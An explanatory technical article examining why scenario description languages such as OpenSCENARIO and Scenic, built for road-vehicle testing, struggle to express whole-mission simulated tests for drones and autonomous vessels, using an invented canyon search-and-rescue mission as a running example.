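# Why scenario languages and simulators struggle to test whole missions of drones and autonomous vessels

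## How a simulated mission test works

Simulation-based testing runs an autonomous vehicle's control software in a virtual world, usually long before the real vehicle operates out of sight. Engineers write down a situation, run it and judge how the vehicle behaved. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists low cost, safety and exact repetition as advantages. A team can simulate a collision or a loss of GPS as often as it likes without damaging anything.

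The best-developed tools for simulated testing come from the car industry and suit short encounters on roads. Drones and autonomous vessels are harder to test because their problems often build up over a whole mission. For example, the wind may rise, satellite positioning may drop out, other traffic may appear, or part of the airspace may close midway. Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) argue in *AutonomyLens* that current scenario languages and simulators handle these conditions poorly. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how a simulated test gets from an idea to a result.

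### Scenes, scenarios and missions

The common vocabulary was made for cars. *Road vehicles* (2022), standard 34501 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a *scene* as a snapshot of everything of interest at one instant: the vehicle, the other actors, the fixed surroundings and the relations between them. A *scenario* is a "sequence of scenes", usually with the tested vehicle in it. In ISO's example, a pedestrian steps into the street ahead of a car travelling at a pre-set speed, and the car should slow down and stop until the pedestrian has crossed.

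*Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) quotes an older wording from the safety standard ISO 21448, which defines a scenario as a "description of the temporal relationship between several scenes". ISO regards the older and newer wordings as equivalent, and neither limits change to traffic. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from ASAM, the industry association behind the OpenSCENARIO language, expressly counts weather and lighting among the changing elements. A scenario therefore describes how a situation unfolds over time, covering the place, the actors, the events and the conditions.

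A *mission* is a task with a goal and several phases, such as launch, search, return and landing. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura et al., 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, gives the example of a robot waiter. One layer of its software breaks the goal of delivering an order into smaller tasks, and another replans when something blocks the way. Mission-level validation checks that the whole system reaches its goal safely from beginning to end. Passing a separate test of each phase is weaker evidence, because a drone's battery drain and position error carry over from one phase to the next.

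In an invented example that later sections also use, a drone spends 30 minutes searching a canyon for a missing person. The setting follows a search-and-rescue case that Agrawal and colleagues sketch, but the numbers are made up.

| Time (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Launch, in a wind of 4 m/s |
| 12:00 | From here the wind rises to 11 m/s |
| 14:00 to 15:30 | No satellite positioning |
| 18:00 | A rescue helicopter enters the canyon |
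| 20:00 | The northern half closes to drones |
| 30:00 | End of the search |

The drone must keep 150 m from the helicopter, leave the closed area within 60 seconds and land with 20 per cent of its battery left.

A maritime counterpart would be a survey boat mapping a harbour approach while the tidal current turns against it. Jamming blocks its satellite positioning for part of the run, and fishing boats cross its survey lines. The boat has to keep clear of them, finish the survey and get home on the energy it carries.

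### From scenario text to verdict

A test starts with a question, such as whether a drone can cope with losing GPS in a strong wind near other aircraft. An engineer describes that situation in a scenario description language, a formal notation that software can run. A simulator then runs the scenario and computes the vehicle's motion, sensor readings and surroundings.

The drone's decisions come from its real control software. In a *software-in-the-loop* test, that software runs on an ordinary computer connected to a simulated vehicle and world. *Simulation*, part of the documentation for the open-source autopilot PX4, describes the exchange. The simulator sends readings from the motion sensors and the satellite receiver, and the control software calculates commands for the motors. The simulator applies those commands to the model vehicle, moves it, and produces the next readings. The two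 programs run in lockstep, so neither gets ahead of the other, and a team can pause a 30-minute search or run it faster than real time.

At 14:00 in the canyon, the simulator stops supplying usable satellite readings. The autopilot has to rely on its remaining sensors, and its position estimate begins to drift. The simulator still has the true position, which PX4 users can log next to the estimate. This is an advantage over a flight test, where the true position may be unknown during an outage.

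Every run produces a *trace*, a time-stamped record of what the vehicle and its surroundings did. Agrawal and colleagues want wind, satellite quality and the movements of other actors recorded alongside the vehicle's telemetry, because without them nobody could tell whether a sideways lurch came from a gust or a bad position estimate.

In a November 2026 run reported in *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026), engineers flew a simulated vertical-take-off aircraft through a complete mission without satellite positioning. They logged the configuration, the version of the weather data, the phases, the commands, the telemetry and how each attempt ended. But they used the terrain model only for display, so the record doesn't show whether the aircraft would have cleared real ground on landing. They also didn't verify separate headwind,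 crosswind and windless runs, so it is hard to say how much the wind contributed.

Traces also expose false status messages. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), language models commanded simulated drones. Thirteen of the failures on PX4 came from one defect in the researchers' own mission executor, the component that carries out a plan. The executor accepted the plan and reported that the mission had started, but never flew it. In 11 of these cases, the model's plan was correct. Someone reading only the status messages would have thought the mission was under way, and the final score alone would have led them to blame the plan.

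The *test oracle* turns a trace into a verdict. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. Formally, it is a partial function from a sequence of stimuli and responses to true or false. "Partial" means that it gives no result for some runs, which a person then has to judge. An oracle needs something to compare the run with, so a scenario alone is not a test. Chur and colleagues give a test case four parts: the state beforehand, the input, the expected outcome and the state afterwards. The list in ISO 34505, *Road vehicles* (2025), also includes expected results.

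For a whole mission, the expected outcome can be that enough vehicles finish their tasks on time, rather than that none collide. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications*, present a language called SCSL and try it on a team of rovers salvaging goods from dangerous ground. The operators send *n* rovers for *m* items, with *n* larger than *m*, because they expect some to get stuck or break down. The test passes if at least *m* rovers arrive by a first deadline and at least *k* of them, where *k* may be smaller than *m*, return with an item by a second.

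The canyon's oracle would check the distance to the helicopter from 18:00 onwards, the drone's position at 21:00, and the battery at touchdown. A drone that never took off could pass all these checks if it sat in the southern half with a full battery and the helicopter kept away. The tester therefore has to add a requirement that the drone searched, such as a minimum share of the canyon floor seen by its camera. The rover criterion doesn't need this addition because it counts items brought home.

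### From words to fixed values

Engineers rarely start with exact numbers and instead move through levels of abstraction. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction* distinguishes four levels. A *functional* scenario is a description in words, which people would ordinarily call "abstract". An *abstract* scenario is formal and machine-readable, and specifies relations that must hold but leaves the values open. A *logical* scenario gives ranges for the parameters, and a *concrete* scenario fixes every value.

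The motorway entries below are from *Scenario Description Language for Automated Driving Systems* by Zhang, Khastgir and Jennings, except the abstract entry, which is from ASAM.

| Level | Motorway | Canyon (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A straight three-lane motorway | The wind rises during the search and positioning fails for a while |
| Abstract | An emergency vehicle cuts in from the right on any road with at least two lanes | Positioning fails after the wind has risen and returns before the helicopter enters |
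| Logical | Three lanes, each 3.5 to 4.5 m wide; curvature 0 to 5 degrees | Wind rises to 8–14 m/s, starting between minutes 10 and 15; outage starts between minutes 13 and 16 and lasts 30–180 seconds |
| Concrete | Three lanes, each 4 m wide; curvature 0 | Wind rises to 11 m/s from minute 12; outage from 14:00 to 15:30 |

Ranges can allow unintended combinations of values. The logical canyon scenario allows the outage to start at minute 13 and the wind to rise at minute 15, which breaks the order in the row above it. ASAM warns of the same problem for cars, where the chosen speed, duration and distance may be physically impossible together, and recommends keeping the abstract version to check the values against.

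*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) defines the levels mathematically. Let *T* be a stretch of time and *S* the set of all possible scenes. A concrete scenario is a function *C*: *T* → *S*, which assigns a scene to every moment. A logical scenario is a function from a space of parameters to concrete scenarios, so each choice of parameter values gives one concrete scenario. An abstract scenario is a set of constraints in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about time such as "always" and "within 60 seconds".

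Strictly defined, the concrete scenario *C* exists only after the run, because it includes the tested vehicle's path. Before the run, the scenario's author can supply a starting scene and the models that move everything else. Putze and colleagues note that tests need this incomplete kind of concrete scenario, because the system under test has to determine its own path.

Much of what happens in a long mission is outside the scenario author's control. The author can schedule the closure for 20:00 but can't decide where the drone will be by then. If it is in the southern half, nothing forces it to leave, and the run ends without an error even though the intended situation never occurred. Engineers can catch such a silent failure only if they also check that the scenario took place. ASAM provides for these checks, which it calls validity criteria.

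### Three senses of "changing over time"

People who ask for scenarios that "evolve" may be asking for any of three things.

Conditions can change during a run. In the canyon, the wind and satellite signal change, and the helicopter arrives. Many drone tests include disturbances but keep their settings constant during a run. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) has a benchmark of 20 scenarios for fixed-wing drones. Each scenario's definition includes a mission profile, a random seed, a duration, and values for steady wind, gusts and turbulence. Turbulence varies from second to second, but the list has no entry for making the steady wind more than double at minute 12.

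Requirements can also change within a run. At 19:59 the drone may fly in the northern half, but at 21:01 the same position is a violation. The oracle has to apply the rule in force at each moment, so the trace must record the rules along with the weather. Changing rules also interact with changing conditions. Suppose the drone's top speed through the air is 15 m/s and the way out of the closed area lies straight upwind. In the wind at launch, it would move at 11 m/s over the ground and cover 660 m in the 60 seconds allowed, but in the stronger wind at minute 20, it moves at 4 m/s and covers only 240 m. The drone could therefore pass separate tests of the wind and the closure but fail when they are combined.

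Finally, tests can change between runs without anything unusual happening during a run. Agrawal and colleagues describe a drone that loses its target near dense foliage, during gusts and with poor satellite reception. Their proposed system would respond by generating follow-up scenarios with stronger gusts, a different path for the target, or an earlier loss of signal. The UAV Testing Competition, the case study in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), relies on similar automatic test generation. Competing programs place box-shaped obstacles in an area of 70 by 40 m along a given flight mission, and they earn points for bringing the drone close to an obstacle and for producing varied tests. A program can do this very well without being able to close half the area mid-flight.

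### The ten-second cut-in

In a standard car test, the road makes much of this unnecessary. A car drives along a motorway, another car moves into its lane just ahead, and the test ends ten seconds later. At 110 km/h, the tested car has travelled about 300 m by then, nearly all of it along a lane whose shape the author took from a map.

In the scenario language that Zhang and colleagues propose, the user places a car by naming a road and a lane, and the lane determines which way the car points. The user places a second car in one of eight positions relative to the first, and can choose from 36 manoeuvres, including a lane change combined with a cut-in. A canyon has no lanes to indicate a drone's heading or likely path, and the user must also specify the drone's height.

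Rules for motorways are also comparatively settled. Neurohr and colleagues recount that a car manufacturer could derive logical scenarios for automated lane keeping from UN Regulation No. 157, and ISO 34502, *Road vehicles* (2022), offers a complete framework for evaluating safety on limited-access highways. The weather and the traffic law do not change during the ten seconds, and the battery hardly matters.

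Longer missions also require more simulated time. Testing every combination of ten values from each of the four ranges in the logical canyon scenario takes 10,000 runs, or 5,000 hours of simulated flight. The same number of cut-ins takes about 28 hours.

### Five views

There are five main views of why the tools fall short for missions and what would help.

- Driving-scenario languages and their simulators do not fit air and sea, Agrawal and colleagues argue, because they assume structured places with settled rules.
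- The existing languages can grow to fit, since OpenSCENARIO already lets users add actors and actions to its domain model, the list of things it knows, as ASAM's *Introduction* (2026) explains.
- Missions need languages built for the purpose, with deadlines and participants that come and go, and SCSL from Peleska and colleagues is one attempt.
- The notation matters less than the labour of writing scenarios and building simulated places by hand, some of which language models could take over.
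- Simulation will always leave something out, so teams should follow it with staged trials on real hardware and in the field, as Jiang and colleagues recommend.

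## The case that driving-scenario languages do not fit air and sea

Agrawal and colleagues name three tools as de facto standards: OpenSCENARIO, the city-driving simulator CARLA, and Scenic, a language for specifying scenarios and generating scenes. They argue that all three suit places where a road network and traffic rules give every term a clear meaning, so scenario authors can leave much unstated. "Cut-in", for example, is precise on a motorway because everyone agrees where the lanes are, but above a canyon or in a harbour approach it could describe almost any crossing of paths.

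Aircraft and vessels also meet conditions that the paper describes as hard to express in these languages: wind and currents, degraded satellite positioning, rules that change during the mission, and a mix of people, animals and other autonomous machines. In a motorway cut-in, the danger comes from another driver, so a language that can specify what other drivers do covers most of the test. With several of these conditions, the danger comes from elsewhere. In the canyon, gusts push the drone off course and a satellite outage corrupts its position estimate. Agrawal and colleagues point out that such disturbances act directly on the software loops that estimate the drone's state and control it. A scenario could therefore describe every other aircraft correctly and still omit the cause of a crash.

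The evidence for this diagnosis is thin. AutonomyLens, a four-page paper about an early-stage design, asserts the gap in a few paragraphs without a systematic survey of languages or simulators. Agrawal and colleagues don't report trying to write a drone mission in OpenSCENARIO to see where it fails. Their only reference for the language is a 2020 concept paper from ASAM. At that time OpenSCENARIO was a low-level format for simulators to read, and a dedicated scenario language was one of several ideas for making it easier to write. ASAM has since released that language and revised it twice, so the claim needs checking against the current version.

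### Two languages called OpenSCENARIO

ASAM maintains two separate OpenSCENARIO standards, which older papers call 1.x and 2.x. According to ASAM's *5 Backward compatibility*, it split them to prevent confusion, and they are now called OpenSCENARIO XML and OpenSCENARIO DSL (for "domain-specific language"). A file written for one does not work in the other.

The current DSL version is 2.2.0, dated 19 March 2026. XML 1.4 is also final. Its specification is dated 8 May 2026, and ASAM (2026) gives 19 May as the release date. Both standards are in maintenance mode, although ASAM still collects change requests.

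An XML scenario is a *storyboard*, a nested script of who does what and when. In ASAM's *8.3 Execution*, a storyboard contains stories, and a story contains acts. Each act assigns manoeuvres to groups of actors, a manoeuvre consists of events, and an event consists of actions. A *trigger* starts an event when a condition becomes true, such as a car coming within a set distance of the car ahead. ASAM's *7.4 Actions* separates private actions, which belong to one actor, from global actions, which change such things as the weather or a traffic signal.

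For the canyon, the author would set a wind of 4 m/s at the start of the storyboard. After 720 seconds of simulated time, an event would raise the wind to 11 m/s. The event doesn't have to repeat the temperature or the fog, because any weather condition it omits stays the same.

The DSL reads more like a computer program. It has *actors*, such as a vehicle, a person or the environment, which can perform *actions*. *Modifiers* narrow an action down. In a code sample from ASAM's *7.4 Expressions*, a car performs the action `drive` with the modifier `speed([80kph..120kph])`, which allows any speed between 80 and 120 km/h.

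Scenario authors combine actions with three operators. `serial` runs them one after another, `parallel` runs them at the same time, and `one_of` picks one from a list. In the canyon, `one_of` could bring the helicopter in from the north or south end, and `parallel` lets the wind change while the missing person walks.

A DSL scenario usually describes many possible runs. In ASAM's *7.6 Semantics*, a scenario specifies the set of traces it accepts. The tool then has to produce a run that falls within that set. This suits a long mission because an author can write the abstract canyon scenario directly, fixing the order of events but not their times.

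In both languages, an author can schedule an event for minute 12 or minute 20, or trigger it when another event occurs. The restrictions come from the vocabulary, which is made for roads even though the grammar is general. ASAM (2026) describes the DSL's domain model as representing the central concepts of the "on-road driving domain". The standard's formal scope is much wider, as ASAM's *1 Scope* covers driving simulation "or any application that utilizes scenario descriptions".

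### The wind in the canyon

The DSL's wind action takes two values, a speed and a direction, according to ASAM's *8.11 Environment actions*. Either can be changed without the other. If the canyon wind blows from the south, the change at 12:00 looks like this, leaving out the line that imports the standard library:

```
scenario canyon_wind:
    env: environment

    do serial:
        env.wind(speed: 4.0mps, direction: 180deg, duration: 720s)
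        env.wind(speed: 11.0mps, direction: 180deg, duration: 1080s)
```

By default, a wind action ends only when another begins. Each line therefore has a duration, 12 minutes for the first and 18 for the second, so that the first can end and the next begin.

The same few lines can express the wind ranges of the logical scenario. A scenario writer replaces `11.0mps` with `[8.0mps..14.0mps]` and `720s` with `[600s..900s]`, then fixes the length of the whole sequence at 1,800 seconds instead of fixing the length of the second action. The diagnosis is wrong about the language when it comes to wind that changes during a mission, which is the simplest case of an evolving environment.

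It is right about almost everything else to do with wind. At a place (*x*, *y*, *z*) and a time *t*, real wind has three components:

**w**(*x*, *y*, *z*, *t*) = (*w*ₓ, *w*ᵧ, *w*_z)

With *x* pointing east, *y* north and *z* up, the code above describes a wind of (0, 4, 0) before 720 seconds and (0, 11, 0) afterwards, at every point in the canyon.

ASAM's *8.10 Environment actors* defines wind direction in the ground plane, so the wind's vertical component is always zero. A scenario author has no standard field for an updraught along the canyon wall. The wind also has no position, so the drone can't fly out of a sheltered side canyon into its full force.

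Other weather conditions do vary from place to place. In the release candidate for XML 1.4, ASAM's *Class Weather* gives temperature and pressure at height zero and requires the simulator to calculate them at each actor's height. Fog has a bounding box, so an author can fill one end of the canyon with it. ASAM could presumably add a similar rule or box for wind, but the XML text has neither.

The DSL also has no way to state how turbulent the air is. It defines wind speed as an expected value, and the suggested estimate is a rolling average over a short interval, such as three seconds. With a three-second average, a one-second gust of 20 m/s in a steady wind of 11 m/s would appear as 14 m/s. Scenario writers can add longer gusts as separate wind actions.

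The wind action also has no parameter for how quickly the wind rises, so in the code above the wind speed jumps instantly from 4 to 11 m/s. An author who wants a gradual rise over two minutes could write 14 steps of 0.5 m/s each, which is clumsy but works.

Moving a scenario between the two standards can also cause errors because they define wind direction differently. In XML 1.3.1, ASAM's *Class Wind* gives the direction the wind blows *towards*, in radians from the *x*-axis. The DSL gives the direction it comes *from*, in degrees clockwise from north. The canyon's south wind is therefore 180 degrees in the DSL and π/2 radians, or 90 degrees, in XML. An engineer who only converted 180 degrees to radians would get a wind from the east.

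That mistake could change the test result. In the earlier example, the drone had a top speed of 15 m/s and covered only 240 m in its 60 seconds against the 11 m/s headwind. If it flies south in a crosswind of the same strength, its ground speed is √(15² − 11²), or about 10.2 m/s, and it covers about 610 m. A drone 400 m inside the closed area would pass a test it should have failed.

Even if a scenario specifies wind correctly, the wind may not affect the drone. The XML standard includes elements for weather, but ASAM notes that it does not specify how a simulator should interpret them. A simulator could use the 11 m/s wind only to move the trees, and the run would finish normally without testing the drone in wind. ASAM warns that for car scenarios, too, different simulators may produce different results from the same file.

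### Satellites, water and airspace

The DSL's environment actions cover air, rain, snow, wind, fog, clouds and the positions of the sun and moon. None of them affects satellite positioning, so an author can't use them to switch off satellite navigation. The environment actor does have a latitude and longitude, but simulators use these to calculate the positions of the sun and moon.

The rest of the domain model doesn't fill the gap. The table of contents for version 2.2.0 (ASAM, 2026) lists chapters on road networks, traffic lights, movement and the environment, but none on sensors. The reason is how car companies divide the work. ASAM's *8.1 Domain model introduction* (2026) explains that the DSL aligns with OSI, another ASAM standard, so that sensor models can reuse information from the scenario. A team can put a sensor fault in the sensor model without changing the scenario.

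That division works when a fault lasts for the whole test. But in the canyon, the outage has to start after the wind rises and end before the helicopter enters. If the wind is in the scenario and the outage is in a sensor model, neither file contains the order of events, so someone who moves the wind change from minute 12 to minute 15 has to remember to move the outage too.

The omission is larger at sea, because neither the DSL's environment actions nor XML's weather fields include currents, waves or tides. For the survey boat in the harbour approach, an author can specify the rainfall in millimetres per hour but not how the water moves. Scripting the boat's drift by hand wouldn't help, because the boat is the system under test and its own control software has to steer against the current.

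The DSL's model also doesn't include airspace. Its top-level entities are physical objects, the environment and maps, and the maps describe road networks. A scenario writer can check whether the drone is still in the northern half of the canyon at 21:00 by comparing its coordinates with a line across the canyon. But the DSL has no standard way to represent the closure itself, which would need boundaries, upper and lower altitude limits, a starting time and some way of reaching the drone's software.

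The scenario author also cannot put up a barrier at minute 20 as a workaround, because a `stationary_object`, such as a building, has one location for the whole scenario, and the author must set it before the action starts.

Driving, too, has rules that change during a run. A traffic light makes the same position on the road legal at one moment and forbidden at the next. OpenSCENARIO XML has long had actions for traffic signals, and version 1.4 adds *lane layers* to represent roadworks better, along with an action that sets which layer an actor prefers. Agrawal and colleagues are right that OpenSCENARIO offers nothing equivalent for airspace. Its changing rules are tied to lanes and signals, which do not exist for a drone in a canyon.

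### A helicopter with axles

The complaint about mixed traffic doesn't hold for people and animals, which both standards include. The DSL has a `person` and an `animal` actor, and ASAM's *Enumeration PedestrianCategory* includes animals among XML's pedestrians. A scenario needs no new vocabulary to include the missing person in the canyon or a deer that diverts the drone's camera.

XML 1.4 adds aircraft and boats to its list of vehicle types, but the new labels don't provide a way to make a helicopter fly. ASAM's *Enumeration VehicleCategory* calls each of the new categories "deliberately generic". They were added as part of an effort to give all of ASAM's simulation standards the same list of road users and vehicles. According to the proposal, ASAM's *Align definition of traffic participants across OpenX standards*, the definitions didn't match, so companies had to write their own conversions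 between tools.

ASAM's *8.7 Physical object actors*, in the second release candidate for version 2.2.0 of the DSL, lists aircraft and watercraft as categories of the actor `vehicle` but restricts that actor to land vehicles. Every vehicle must have a list of axles and a rear overhang, which is the distance from the rear axle to the end of the vehicle, so even a rescue helicopter on skids would need a rear axle. Every vehicle must also have an intended infrastructure, chosen from ordinary road lanes, pavements, cycle lanes, railways, and lanes for trams, buses, taxis or shared cars.

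An author can avoid this by using `movable_object`, a more general actor that ASAM illustrates with a rock and a ball. It has a position and a velocity in three dimensions, and the DSL's general movement actions apply to it. With both aircraft defined this way, the most important safety check in the canyon takes one expression:

`drone.object_distance(reference: helicopter, direction: euclidean)`

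This gives the straight-line distance between the two, which the author can compare with the required 150 m. The DSL has five methods for measuring an object's distance from something else. Three of them use coordinates along and across a road, but this one works anywhere.

Some definitions that look general still contain assumptions about cars. The `speed` of a movable object, for instance, is

speed = √(*v*ₓ² + *v*ᵧ²) · sign(*v*ₓ)

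where *v*ₓ is its forward velocity and *v*ᵧ its sideways velocity. The vertical velocity does not appear. A drone that drops straight down at 5 m/s has a speed of zero, so a check that the drone has stopped would succeed while it was falling.

The bounding box, the simple block that represents an object's shape, causes a similar problem. Its height includes the clearance under the object, so it "always goes from the top to the ground". This adds a few centimetres to a car but, taken literally, turns a drone hovering at 80 m into a column 80 m tall. The DSL's `time_to_collision` method calculates when two boxes would touch, so it would report an imminent collision between a hiker walking along the canyon floor and a drone far overhead.

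These definitions could do more harm than the missing fields. An author who looks for a tidal current in the DSL will soon discover that there isn't one, but may use `speed` and `time_to_collision` without suspecting a problem and get the wrong verdict from a scenario that runs without errors.

### Coverage of the two example missions

ASAM lets users add to the domain model because, in its words, "no committee can predict" every actor and action an industry will need. The last column below lists additions a team could define. Defining a new action gives it a name and parameters, but someone still has to implement it in each simulator.

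| Needed for the missions | In the standard now | Absent from the standard | Possible by user extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing wind | Speed and horizontal direction, which an author can change at any time | Updraughts, turbulence, differences between places | A wind action with a vertical component, a region and a turbulence level |
| Lost satellite positioning | Nothing | Satellite signals and position errors | An action that starts and ends an outage |
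| Currents and waves | A `watercraft` category | Any description of moving water | A sea actor with current and wave actions |
| Closed airspace | Coordinates to check the drone's position against | Volumes of air with limits and opening times | A zone actor that opens and closes |
| Helicopter | An `aircraft` category; a generic movable object; straight-line distance | Flight manoeuvres; an aircraft without axles | An aircraft actor that can climb and hover |
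| People and animals | Both, as actors of their own | Little that the canyon needs | Extra behaviour for either |

The gaps are mainly in what different tools can share. Agrawal and colleagues concede that most simulators already let developers add actors, apply wind, disrupt satellite positioning and record telemetry. But each simulator has its own commands, so developers have to translate a test by hand for every one they use. A team with two simulators would write the canyon's 90-second outage twice. One version might cut the signal completely while the other only made it noisier. OpenSCENARIO does not define an outage, so the team could not use it to tell which version was right.

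## The case for extending existing languages

A scenario language can be general without a built-in term for every event, as long as users can define their own. If they can define a satellite outage, its absence from OpenSCENARIO is a gap in a library, and a library is much easier to add to than a language. On this view, drones and vessels need shared libraries of aerial and marine terms, and tools that can run scenarios written with them, rather than a new notation.

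ASAM (2022) made the DSL extensible because no committee could foresee every need, and it expected later projects to consider adding useful extensions to the standard. For example, one drone company's definition of an outage could become part of the standard.

### Adding an outage to OpenSCENARIO

ASAM's *9.3 Extending the domain model* shows two ways to build on existing types. A user can derive a new type from an existing one, so that a `horse` is an `animal` with an added gallop. The user can also add to an existing type with the keyword `extend`, for example to give every `person` a `jump` action. ASAM recommends looking first for an existing actor that could perform the new action.

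For the canyon's outage, the environment actor is a reasonable choice. It already controls the wind, and jamming or steep rock walls can affect every receiver in the area. An invented extension, followed by a scenario that uses it, could look like this:

```
enum gnss_fault: [no_signal, noisy, false_position]

extend environment:
    action gnss_outage:
        fault: gnss_fault

scenario canyon_outage:
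    env: environment

    do serial:
        env.wind(speed: 4.0mps, direction: 180deg, duration: 720s)
        parallel:
            env.wind(speed: 11.0mps, direction: 180deg, duration: 1080s)
            serial:
                wait elapsed(120s)
                env.gnss_outage(fault: no_signal, duration: 90s)
```

The lines above `scenario` would go in a shared library. They don't declare a duration because actions already have an optional one, as ASAM's *8.8 Movement actions* explains. The outage begins two minutes after the wind rises, even if an author changes when the wind rises.

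Each simulator still needs its own implementation, because the ASAM standard doesn't define how a new action connects to the simulator. The simulator's developers or the team using it must write code that withholds the satellite readings at 14:00 and restores them at 15:30. They also have to agree on details that the action's name doesn't specify, such as whether the receiver reports no position or repeats the last one.

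OpenSCENARIO XML divides the work in the same way. ASAM describes its user-defined actions as a "customized contract" between the scenario designer and the simulation provider. Eclipse Foundation's *Mapping of OpenSCENARIO Actions* traces such a command through openPASS, an open-source driving simulator. A common programming interface receives the command, and openPASS stores it and passes it to the components that control the vehicle. A separate message format also has a field for it. A drone simulator would need an equivalent chain ending at the satellite receiver.

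A team could at least check its different implementations against a shared definition. Two companies with separate definitions would gain much less, since neither could run the other's scenarios without translating them.

Extensions can also have side effects. ASAM's jump example adds an age to `person`, so that people over 60 jump less than 10 cm. Every person in the scenario then has a random age, including those who never jump.

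### Scenic's smaller core

Scenic has less built into it than OpenSCENARIO. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, describe a language that contains only general geometric concepts and leaves cars, roads and the direction of traffic to libraries. It is a probabilistic programming language, which means that a program defines a probability distribution from which the software draws samples. The distribution covers the starting scene and the actors' behaviour over time. An invented program for the canyon might begin like this:

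```
param wind_speed = Range(8, 14)
ego = new Drone at (0, 0, 40)
hiker = new Hiker on canyon_floor
require (distance to hiker) > 500
```

`Range(8, 14)` makes every wind speed from 8 to 14 m/s equally likely, and `on canyon_floor` puts the hiker at a random point on the ground. If the hiker is within 500 m of the drone, Scenic discards the scene and draws another. More code can give the hiker a *behaviour*, a policy that chooses an action at each time step, so that the hiker walks towards the sound of the drone in some runs and stays put in others.

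A requirement can also apply to the whole run. Let *P*(τ) be the probability of a run τ before the author adds any requirement, and let *p* be the total probability of all runs that meet the requirement. Scenic produces each of those runs with probability *P*(τ)/*p* and never produces the others. Scenic's *Statements Reference* describes soft requirements. For example, `require[0.75]` enforces a condition with a probability of 75 per cent, so the condition holds in at least that share of the samples.

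This makes `require` a good way to catch silent failures. An author can require the drone to be in the northern half of the canyon when that half closes, and Scenic will discard the runs in which the closure had no effect. But `require` is unsuitable for pass criteria. If an author required the drone to always stay 150 m from the helicopter, Scenic would discard the failures the test was meant to find.

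Fremont and colleagues describe two steps for connecting a new simulator to Scenic. A developer first writes a small library that defines the available objects and the geometry of the place, which is where the names `Drone`, `Hiker` and `canyon_floor` come from. The developer then writes an interface that converts Scenic's scenes into the simulator's format and, for scenarios that unfold over time, sends the simulator's state back to Scenic.

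In 2021 the library of models looked like a serious obstacle. Afzal, Le Goues and Timperley argued in *GzScenic* (2021) that it was nearly impossible to write Scenic models in advance for Gazebo, a general-purpose robot simulator, because each domain needs its own. A farm robot needs plants and tractors, for example, while a warehouse robot needs shelves and boxes. Developers of a driving simulator write the models once, since most users want the same cars and roads.

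GzScenic avoided this by generating Scenic models automatically from Gazebo's model files. It treated every object as a rectangle on a flat plane and produced only static scenes. It could export a mission's waypoints to a file, but users had to write the program that turned them into a mission.

Scenic's developers have since removed the main technical limits. They extended the language to three dimensions in 2023, and *Scenic for ROS* (Torfah, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows it controlling full Gazebo simulations of a Toyota household robot. But the argument about domains still applies to drones and boats, because a library of warehouse shelves doesn't include canyon walls or tidal currents.

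### Into three dimensions

Earlier versions of Scenic treated the world as flat, which suited driving but couldn't properly represent the surroundings of aircraft and underwater vehicles. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) gave objects precise three-dimensional shapes and orientations. Scenic now checks whether one object is visible from another by tracing rays between them and testing for obstructions. Users can also write requirements in linear temporal logic, using the operators "always", "eventually", "next" and "until".

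One of the two case studies tested a robot vacuum cleaner, which had to clean at least a third of a furnished room within five minutes. Scenic generated rooms with 0 to 16 toys on the floor, and the researchers ran 25 simulations for each number of toys. The average robustness margin fell as the number of toys rose, and with 16 toys the robot failed in 44 per cent of runs. Scenic 2 could not have produced these rooms, because it would have treated a robot under a table as a collision.

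The other case study generated images for a self-driving car's vision system. The researchers wanted a crossing car to stay hidden behind buildings until it was less than 75 m away, and they wrote this as a single line:

`require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75`

Both features would be useful in the canyon. Ray tracing could show whether a ridge hides the missing person from the drone's camera, and an "until" requirement could keep the helicopter out of sight until shortly before it arrives. But both case studies took place on the ground. A boat on the surface of a three-dimensional ocean model, or a submarine inside it, appears in the paper only as an illustration. Such a model describes the shape of the water, so the simulator would have to supply any current.

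Scenic's best-known aviation study also took place on the ground. It tested TaxiNet, a Boeing neural network that uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway's centreline. According to Torfah and colleagues, the aircraft strayed more than the permitted 1.5 m from the line in 45 per cent of runs and left the runway in 9 per cent. After the team retrained the network on a training set of the same size generated with Scenic, those figures fell to 17 and 0.6 per cent. This is good evidence that Scenic helps to find and fix failures, but following a runway centreline is much more like driving on a road than flying through a canyon.

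A newer study, *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), simulated a quadrotor flying along a wall in wind, with good or poor satellite reception. The drone had to stay clear of the wall and the ground, but move closer to either if it was too far away. Poor reception made some position readings badly wrong. Strong wind tilted the drone, and its camera-based positioning lost track of the ground.

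The researchers saved time by simulating only some of the conditions. In 53 per cent of the scenes, the drone met every condition its sensor and control guarantees required, so they relied on mathematical proofs and assumed specifications. They simulated the other 47 per cent. After eight hours of simulation, they established with 99.9 per cent confidence that the drone met its requirements in at least 99.81 per cent of runs. Testing the whole system without this shortcut gave 99.61 per cent.

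The shortcut wouldn't help in the canyon, because every run there includes an outage and so falls outside the guaranteed conditions. The researchers also chose to keep reception either good or poor for a whole run, though Scenic doesn't require this, since a behaviour can contain any Python code. A team could write one that switches reception off at minute 14, if the simulator supports it.

Underwater uses are harder to find. The *Scenic* project page from the open-source office at the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC OSPO) lists maritime work among the language's industrial uses but gives no example. *eStonefish-Scenes* (2025) describes a dataset made with the underwater simulator Stonefish, for which the researchers wrote their own Python script to place corals at random points on the seabed and turn each one to match the slope. Scenic 3.0 can do much the same with its `on` command,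 which suggests that the language could describe the seabed but nobody had built a convenient connection to the simulator.

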